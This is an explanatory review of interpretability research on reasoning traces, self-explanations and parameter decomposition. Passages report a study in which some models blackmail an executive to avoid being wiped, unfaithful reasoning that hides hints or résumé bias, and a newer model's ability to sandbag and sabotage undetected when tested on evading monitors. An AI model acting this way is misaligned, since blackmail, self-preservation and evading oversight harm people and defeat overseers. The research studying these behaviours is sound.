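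The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered accuracy. A sentence that lowered the share of correct answers from 80% to 40% would score 0.33, and a sentence that moved the model from one wrong answer to another could score highly without affecting accuracy. The score is also noisy. With 50 continuations, the 40% in the example has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations remain after step 3. A trace of 144 sentences can require about 14,400 continuations, even though each batch is used as the "kept" set for one sentence and the "replaced" set for the next.

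### Plans and doubts

Bogdan and colleagues used a language model to sort the sentences by function. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that go back on an earlier step, were more important on average than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first leads toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero does not count. The accuracy of the continuations declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first.

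An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses the role of sentence 13, which is a plan, because a plan doesn't help until the model has carried it out. Calculations were the most important type of sentence by that method.

The two results are compatible if plans determine which calculations the model writes, and the calculations then supply the answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) offers some support for this. Removing every letter from finished mathematical reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, and accuracy was still 83% when all natural language was removed and the remaining lines were shuffled. A plan can therefore determine the answer while the model is writing but contribute almost nothing once the calculations are written, so its measured importance depends on whether the analyst lets the later text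 change.

### Comparison with attention

Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with two measurements inside the model. For every attention head, they calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work.

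Removing the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 heads that were mostly others from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads removed, the gap was much smaller, at 49% and 53%. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference is clear only when the removals severely damage the model.

The other measurement, attention suppression, leaves the text as it is, blocks all attention to one sentence, and records how the predictions for every later token change. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas rerunning the model also includes effects that pass through other sentences. In the base-16 problem, suppression showed a link between the sentence where the model first mentions checking its answer of 20 and a much later one stating that leading zeros do not count.

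Both measurements agree only weakly with the reruns. The attention a sentence receives from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences. Suppression had a correlation of 0.20 with the effects between pairs of sentences, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlations were positive in at least 18 of the 20 traces, and Bogdan and colleagues consider them substantial because reruns are noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Still, a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. Attention is also a poor substitute for reruns because checks of earlier work received a lot of it but had little influence on the final answer.

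### Sentences the model would not have written

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take less compute. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant reads company emails. The assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair, and some models respond by blackmailing him.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model's reasoning in another context. The researchers compared these with sentences the model itself wrote when it continued from the same point, keeping only the model's sentences that had the intended meaning.

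The sentences from elsewhere hardly changed the rate of blackmail on average, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100%. Many of the sentences from elsewhere fitted badly, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. For example, after the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model continued in one trace to discuss the executive's keycard. An analyst who tried only such edits would wrongly conclude that doubt doesn't affect the rate of blackmail.

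Some of the advantage of the model's own sentences may come from their content rather than their origin, because they can refer to the plan the model is considering and stock phrases cannot. On MATH problems, however, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately afterwards in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Handwritten edits can work, but when one has no effect, the analyst can't tell whether the idea is irrelevant or the sentence was out of place.

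### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence does not stop the model from expressing the same idea again. If the idea returns two sentences later, the final answers may barely change, and the deleted sentence will look unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience. They rerun the model from the sentence and look for the closest match anywhere in the new text. If the match is close enough, they rerun from there, and they repeat this until the idea stops returning. Its resilience is the number of rounds in which it returns. They also calculate a stricter importance score using only continuations where the idea never comes back.

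They applied this to four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 traces per model and 100 continuations per sentence. On the original importance score, all sentence types looked about equally important. On the stricter score, plans stood out as more important, while self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only 0.001 to 0.003. A change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 46% would score about 0.003. Self-preservation statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

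Macar and colleagues tentatively conclude that these statements look more like rationalisations than causes. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout, so a motive could affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

The high score for plans also needs careful interpretation. Some of these sentences are plans to threaten the executive, and a continuation that never includes such a plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. Selecting continuations without such a plan therefore partly selects the outcome too.

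### Several sentences at once

The same idea can also appear twice in the original trace. In the base-16 problem, the model calculates the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32 and again in sentence 58. From sentence 58 on, the two sentences form an OR pair. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle such cases.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how often removing a single reasoning step changes the answer. The figures range from 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on sentiment classification to 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school mathematics. Redundancy could explain the lowest figure, because if two separate routes are each sufficient, removing any single step leaves one of them intact and the answer never changes. The paper wrongly rejects this explanation on the grounds that the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes. GPT-5.4 may well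 be able to classify sentiment without writing anything down, but removing single steps cannot establish that.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the rest of the trace fixed, remove sentences, and measure how the log-probability of each later sentence changes. They then fit a simple formula:

log-probability of sentence t = constant + sum of the weights of the earlier sentences still present

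On grade-school mathematics, the resulting weights matched the models' behaviour 15% to 30% better than attention suppression did, on Wei and colleagues' measure. One version of the method also removes random pairs of sentences. The extra data improve the weights but do not show which sentences interact, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent an OR or an AND.

Removing steps cumulatively comes closer to measuring their joint effects. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that models could rarely solve without written reasoning. They deleted sentences that gave away the answer on their own and cut each trace at the point where it was sufficient to reach the answer. They then removed further steps one by one, as long as at least four of five attempts still gave the right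 answer and the shortened text remained plausible for the model.

| How they chose the order of removal | Share of steps left at the end |
|---|---|
| From influence measured inside the model | 18–31% |
| At random | 22–33% |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro's reading of the text | 31–43% |

The ranges cover five models and two sets of problems. Most steps can be removed, even from reasoning that the model needs. A random order did nearly as well as the best one, which suggests that a trace may contain many small sets of steps that would each be sufficient, so any one of them is not necessarily the set the model relied on.

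Gemini's ordering of the steps did worse than a random one, so a step that looks important to a reader may not be. A probe trained on the models' internal activity distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini reached at most 60%. This test left out the intermediate steps that were harder to classify.

### Influences that the text does not mention

A trace can also omit something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B, a wrong option. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer noticeably more often, and for each they found a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

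They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have worked by influencing many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. Each such sentence could look negligible if scored alone, even though together they determine the answer.

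In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. Its reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but changing the name on a résumé affected the decision. A statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of this effect to differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote. Much of the bias therefore affected the decision through reasoning that did not state it. In both experiments, the researchers knew which influence to look for and could change it in the prompt, unlike someone reading a single trace.

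### From one problem to another

The résumé experiment also combined findings from many traces. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, reran the model once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. For each group, they then averaged how much its sentences changed the chance of an interview.

A sentence noting that the question was whether to interview the applicant raised the chance on all eight résumés, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. But a sentence noting that the job was a mid-level IT role lowered the chance by 1.0 and 1.6 points on two résumés and raised it by 1.1 points on a third, so the meaning of a sentence does not determine its effect, even within one narrow task.

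The evidence for thought anchors comes from ten mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty for one model. The problems had to be of intermediate difficulty because reruns can't show which sentences affect the answer if the answer is always the same. The results may not apply to easier or harder problems. The blackmail results come from a single scenario.

Pooling many problems can create a different error. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first few tokens of a trace whether the answer will be right. The method ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time across problems, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when both attempts were at the same problem. It had apparently detected which problems were easy rather than which attempts were going well.

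Bulut also tested whether a sudden rise in success during a trace marks a breakthrough. When the length of each continuation is limited, success can rise just because less work remains. Across 178 combinations of a problem and a small model, only one partial trace met Bulut's criteria for having a value that a fresh start could not match. Partial traces did save effort, since continuing beat restarting in all nine comparisons with exactly the same total number of tokens. Differences in remaining work affect sentence scores less, because both sets of continuations start at nearly the same point.

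### Written reasoning as evidence about newer models

Investigators already rely on reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an analysis of traces from a large group of interacting agents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one trace, an agent considered sacrificing its own success for the group. The paper objects that a correct answer does not show that the written steps validly derive it, let alone that they match the model's internal computation.

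The reasoning of the newest models may also be less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

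According to OpenAI, Astra is better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning text rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Forkast also links the less readable reasoning to recurrent depth, a technique that performs extra computation outside the text, but OpenAI's overview does not mention the technique.

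These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, because a model that needs many written steps to solve a problem is less able to leave them out. Rerunning from each sentence can identify which written steps affect the answer, but it cannot recover a step the model never wrote. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

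## Explanations in words tested on altered questions

Counterfactual simulatability tests whether a reader can use an explanation of one of a model's answers to predict, without running the model, how it will answer related, altered questions. Each altered question is a what-if scenario. Rerunning a model from each sentence of its reasoning shows which sentences affected the answer, but not whether an explanation lets a reader make these predictions.

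In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to free-form explanations written by language models, and say they were the first to do so. They introduced two measures, precision and generality.

### Precision and generality

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to five altered questions.

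| Altered question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | Mismatch |
| Can an owl cross a river without a bridge? | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Left out |

If a model's explanation is that all birds can fly, the reader predicts that the model will answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. The reader knows that they can't, but the task is to predict the model's answer. Readers may use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, for example that an owl is a bird. The explanation does not apply to bats, because they are not birds.

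Precision is the share of correct predictions among the questions to which the explanation applies, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

Chen and colleagues calculated one of their similarity scores by dividing the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across both questions, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The owl question shares no words with the others. The four questions form six pairs, three with a similarity of 1/3 and three with 0, so the average is 1/6 and the generality is 0.83. If the fourth question had been "Can owls fly?", the generality would have been 0.67.

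Precision resembles the faithfulness of a circuit, but generality differs from coverage. The bat question affects neither precision nor generality, so an explanation can score well on both while applying to few of the questions a user would ask.

### Convincing explanations that predict badly

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. The models explained each answer either before or after giving it. For each explanation, language models wrote ten altered questions in the yes-or-no task and six in the other. People predicted the models' answers to the altered yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 made the predictions for the other task, after a check showed that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

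On the yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made no clear difference. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

People also rated how convincing the explanations were, judging whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012). Noisy ratings cannot explain this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

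*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap when models edited inputs themselves to try to change their own decisions. Larger models succeeded more often. A prompt built around rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but less likely to change the decision.

The 2023 precision figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted without an explanation. Readers who saw only the original question and answer might have predicted almost as well.

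### Compared with no explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how accurately 28 people predicted model behaviour with and without explanations by GPT-4. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence, however, rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

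Results for newer models are better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made two-way decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The altered cases were real records from the same datasets that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted the decisions with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

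normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. All 18 models had a normalised gain between 11% and 37%, and their accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

These averages include some badly misleading explanations. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

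Self-explanations from these models therefore help readers predict the models' behaviour, at least for simple decisions about structured cases. There is less evidence that they help human readers, because the readers in this experiment were language models.

### A model's own explanation or another model's

An explanation might help only because it draws attention to relevant facts, in which case one from any competent model would help as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had made the same decision but came from a different family. The original model's explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain.

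Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The advantage is consistent but small. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the families, another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of a model's own. Another model that sees only the case and the decision can therefore provide most of what helps the reader.

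### Models trained to explain themselves

Models may explain themselves better with training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as training data. They kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy of it to predict three things:

- which inputs activate a given feature, when the copy receives the feature's direction in place of a word;
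- whether activation patching would change the completion of a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and to what;
- whether removing a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

For comparison, they trained a different model on the same data. The table gives scores out of 100 on new examples. For features, the score is a language model's rating of how well the description matches a reference label. For the other tasks, it is the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

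| Task and model under study | Trained copy | Different model, trained | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Patching in Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Removing a hint, Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 | 9 |

Training on features also helped, to a lesser extent, with kinds of internal state that were not in the training data. With the copy's descriptions, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.50 for whole internal states and 0.32 for the difference between two states. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature gave 0.39 and 0.19. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, so the main results do not show that learning one task helps with another. The patching examples were all short factual sentences, and the hints all had the same form.

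In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used more varied training data. They had a language model look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

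Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which they had not been trained on. They predicted almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations without this training. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

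The two teams disagree about privileged access. Li and colleagues found that the copy did better than the different model on every task. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

The tasks may explain the difference. To predict an answer without a hint, a copy of the model can answer the question itself, which requires no knowledge of its own workings. For describing features, having similar internals seems to matter more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the model under study, described its features as well as the trained copy did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse. A trained copy can therefore be useful even if its success is not evidence of introspection.

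### Several explanations of one answer

A reader could also combine several explanations of the same answer. If the model that answered the eagle question also explained that eagles have wings large enough to lift their weight, the reader could extend the predictions to bats. But the two explanations would give conflicting predictions about penguins, so the reader would need a rule for choosing between them.

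In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) studies three forms of explanation: highlighted words in the input, free-text explanations and reasoning written before the answer. Sun calls them complementary and argues that no single form is enough for every task. This supports matching the form to the task, but it does not establish that a reader with all three predicts the model's behaviour better than a reader with the best one. The thesis's user study examines how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims, rather than predict its behaviour. A direct test would compare predictions made with each form alone and with all three together.

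The closest evidence is discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of prompt edits from a conversation, then also gave it tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, with up to five requests per prediction. None of the three tools they tried improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but rarely connected them, and more descriptions are of little use if the reader still has to guess the connection. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

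### What a correct prediction leaves open

The score depends on which altered questions the researchers ask. Chen and colleagues generated their altered questions from the explanation being tested. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the altered question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. Mayne and colleagues measured a normalised gain ranging from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes cases.

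Training results also depend on how the question is altered. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers. The score for alterations that removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, rose by 35 points, but the score for more general alterations rose by only 2. The two scores use different formulas, but a result on planted cues does not reliably predict results on other questions.

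A reader can make a wrong prediction from a correct explanation, because the model may lack a fact that the reader takes for granted or may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for Qwen3-32B, even a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 78%.

A correct prediction does not show that the model works as the explanation describes. A reader who believes Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The explanation could therefore have almost perfect precision, even though the attribution graph for 36 + 59 contained no sign of carrying. To distinguish the claimed procedure from the real one, an analyst must either test sums on which the two would give different answers or intervene inside the model.

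## A small language model split into parts of its weights

Intervening on a model's internal activity shows how the model handles one input. The weights stay the same for every input, so an explanation of one answer based on the weights behind it might also apply to other answers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into a single set of about 10,000 simple pieces for all inputs, then used them to explain individual predictions.

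This approach is called parameter decomposition. Its first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. It stored each part as a set of weights as large as the whole model, which is impractical for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, used simpler pieces that each belong to a single matrix, but it also worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, call their version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

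They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split the 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLP blocks, which hold about 28 million of the weights, but not the table that converts tokens to vectors and back.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. A rank-one piece does this in the simplest possible way: it measures how strongly the input points in one direction, V, and writes that amount of another direction, U. VPD expresses each matrix W as

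W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a leftover that training pushes towards zero.

A matrix can be split in many ways. For example, the matrix that turns the input (x, y) into (3x + y, 2y) is the sum of pieces A and B below, and also of C and D.

| Piece | Reads | Writes | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | (3, 0) | (3x, 0) |
| B | y | (1, 2) | (y, 2y) |
| C | 3x + y | (1, 0) | (3x + y, 0) |
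| D | y | (0, 2) | (0, 2y) |

If x and y are never active together, A and B are the better split, because every input needs just one of them, whereas the input (0, 1) needs both C and D.

Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands on the pieces:

- Together with Δ, they sum to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
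- Each piece is as simple as possible.

To find out which pieces an input needs, they train a separate transformer to predict the importance g of every piece at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, each piece runs at the strength

strength = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always runs in full, one with 0.4 can drop to 40%, and one with 0 can disappear. Training penalises both high importance values and changes in the model's output. The importance of Δ is always 0, so the model should never need it.

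Rank-one pieces are already simple, but a single piece can still do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. A piece that is fully important on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or 9,967. Two pieces that are each fully important on 500 tokens have a combined penalty of 8,969, so the penalty favours separating the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and say that the field lacks a general one.

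### Why the removals are adversarial

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so SPD tested random ones. VPD also tests random combinations, but adds an adversarial search for the removals that do the most damage.

Random removals can miss a serious flaw. Suppose 100 pieces have an importance of 0 on some input. Half raise the right answer's logit and half lower it, each by 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and running each at a random strength typically shifts it by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that raise the logit lowers it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, they could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random ones.

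However, requiring robustness to every possible removal would be too strict. A network can contain more circuits than it has neurons, and the unused circuits add a little noise to the result. The effect of the 100 pieces on the logit could be such noise, in which case the pieces that raise it on one input may lower it on the next. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem because their proofs had to assume that random-looking errors all reinforce one another. Bushnaq and colleagues deal with the noise by evaluating each choice of removals on a batch of inputs. A single choice can exploit a flaw that many inputs share, but not noise that differs between them.

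### The argument for merging explanations

The requirement about removals is meant to ensure that explanations of separate inputs can be combined. Without it, an analyst could invent a different mechanism for every input. Suppose a single weight multiplies its input by 2, and an analyst splits it into the sum of three pieces, P, Q and R, which multiply by 2, 2 and −2. The analyst claims that the model uses only P on one input and only Q on another. Both explanations reproduce the output, but the difference between P and Q isn't real. Combining them gives P + Q, which multiplies by 4 and is wrong on both inputs.

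The demand excludes this split. If the first input does not need Q, then Q must be harmless there whether it is present or absent, but adding it doubles the output. In general, if S₁ is the set of pieces that explains input x₁, and S₂ the set that explains x₂, then

output on x₁ with S₁ ≈ output on x₁ with S₁ and S₂ together

and the same holds for x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers could merge explanations of single prompts into explanations of narrow tasks, then of wider ones, and eventually of the whole model.

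This follows from the requirement, so it applies to a real split only as far as the split meets it. They say it is unclear whether their split is robust enough. The guarantee also covers only the outputs. Merging the explanations of all inputs would include all of the roughly 10,000 pieces, and the analyst would still have to describe how they work together.

### How closely the pieces reproduce the model

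On average, the model needs 205 of the 9,972 active pieces at each token, or 2.1%. The table shows the model's loss with different pieces in place. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
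| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

In the last three rows, the loss rises as more of the pieces labelled unnecessary are removed, so together these pieces contribute something. With only the needed pieces, the model gives the actual next token about a fifth less probability than the original model does. This is a modest drop for a description that uses 2% of the pieces.

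Adversarial removals do more damage than random ones. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, so the tokens that the original model predicts typically got less than half their usual probability. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the predictions were useless. The split therefore roughly meets the demand when removals are random, but fails it under a long adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but think that much more is achievable.

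Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, the networks that stand in for MLP blocks in Anthropic's attribution graphs, by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. At first, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units. But the transcoders had been trained to copy the output of each block, while VPD had been trained to preserve the final prediction. When they trained transcoders to preserve the final prediction as well, VPD's lead disappeared. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one block.

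| | Tested on the original model's activity | Tested with errors from earlier replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activity | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained with earlier errors seem to have learned to correct one another's mistakes, which the original MLP blocks don't do. VPD's stability is better evidence that it captures the model's own computation than its initial lead was.

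VPD also seems to avoid a problem with transcoders, whose features become narrower as their number grows. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (on a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. They also found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD decomposition. The 2.7% figure is weak evidence, because VPD pieces from different runs often have no close match.

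### Pieces that span several attention heads

Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. In layer 1 (counting from zero), one query piece and one key piece are each important on more than 96% of tokens, and together they direct attention to the last few tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown much of it. An analyst who treats heads as the units, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, would describe this mechanism as several separate heads with similar roles.

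Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", because it works together with two key pieces that respond to those words. The three pieces detect this pattern crudely, and sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Predicting a pronoun

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the pieces fixed and look for the smallest set that still produces the predicted token. They then draw an attribution graph of how strongly these pieces influence one another. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows what happens to this probability with two sets of pieces, one of 6 found without adversarial removals and one of 150 found with them.

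| Pieces kept | Others absent | Others at random strengths | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two easily understood paths. One carries the fact that "princess" is female to the word "lost", and the other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun may follow. Removing the last piece on the first path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

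Still, an analyst who stopped at six pieces would badly underestimate how much of the model is involved. These six pieces promote "her" but do not suppress the pieces that promote other words. The six-piece graph resembles a circuit that scores well because the analyst tested it in only one way.

The larger graph is not a complete explanation either. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to interpret all 150 pieces, and the adversarial search in this test had only four steps. Both sets also give "her" a far higher probability than the original model's 0.586, because the method rewards a high probability for the predicted token rather than a match with the model.

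For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and the adversarial method finds 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces in the "princess" graph, 95 also appear in the "prince" graph at the same positions. These include the pieces that detect the verb, but not those that carry femaleness. When the model ran the "princess" prompt with only the six most basic pieces from the "prince" prompt, it predicted "his", which suggests "his" is the default.

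### Closing a bracket

In the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The adversarial graph has 158 pieces, many of them specialised in brackets and other delimiters. Attention in layers 1 and 2 carries information about the opening bracket to the end of the text, and layer 2 partly relies on what layer 1 has already carried there.

Two MLP pieces have the largest direct influence on the probability of a closing bracket. Removing one lowers it to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The two pieces act almost independently when their effects are measured in odds. The separate removals divide the odds by 6.4 and 3.8, which multiply to 24, and the joint removal divides them by 25. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's report that effects mostly add up when the score is in logits. The pieces seem to overlap when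 their effects are measured in probability, because the separate losses are 39 and 30 percentage points but the joint loss is only 50.

The same example shows how the choice of removals can hide a necessary step. Removing the layer 1 attention output pieces at the last position from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. When the analysts removed them from the graph and also removed every piece outside the graph, the probability stayed at about 1. It fell only with adversarial removals, which brought it to 0.021.

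### What an attribution graph does not explain

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation. In their graphs, the influence of one piece on another is

influence = activity of the source × sensitivity of the target to the source × importance of the source

Influence measures the strength of a connection on one prompt, not the rule by which the target combines its inputs. Suppose two fully important sources have activities a = 3 and b = 2. Each has an influence of 6 whether the target computes a × b or 2a + 3b, so the two graphs are identical. But if a falls to zero, a × b falls to 0 and 2a + 3b falls to 6.

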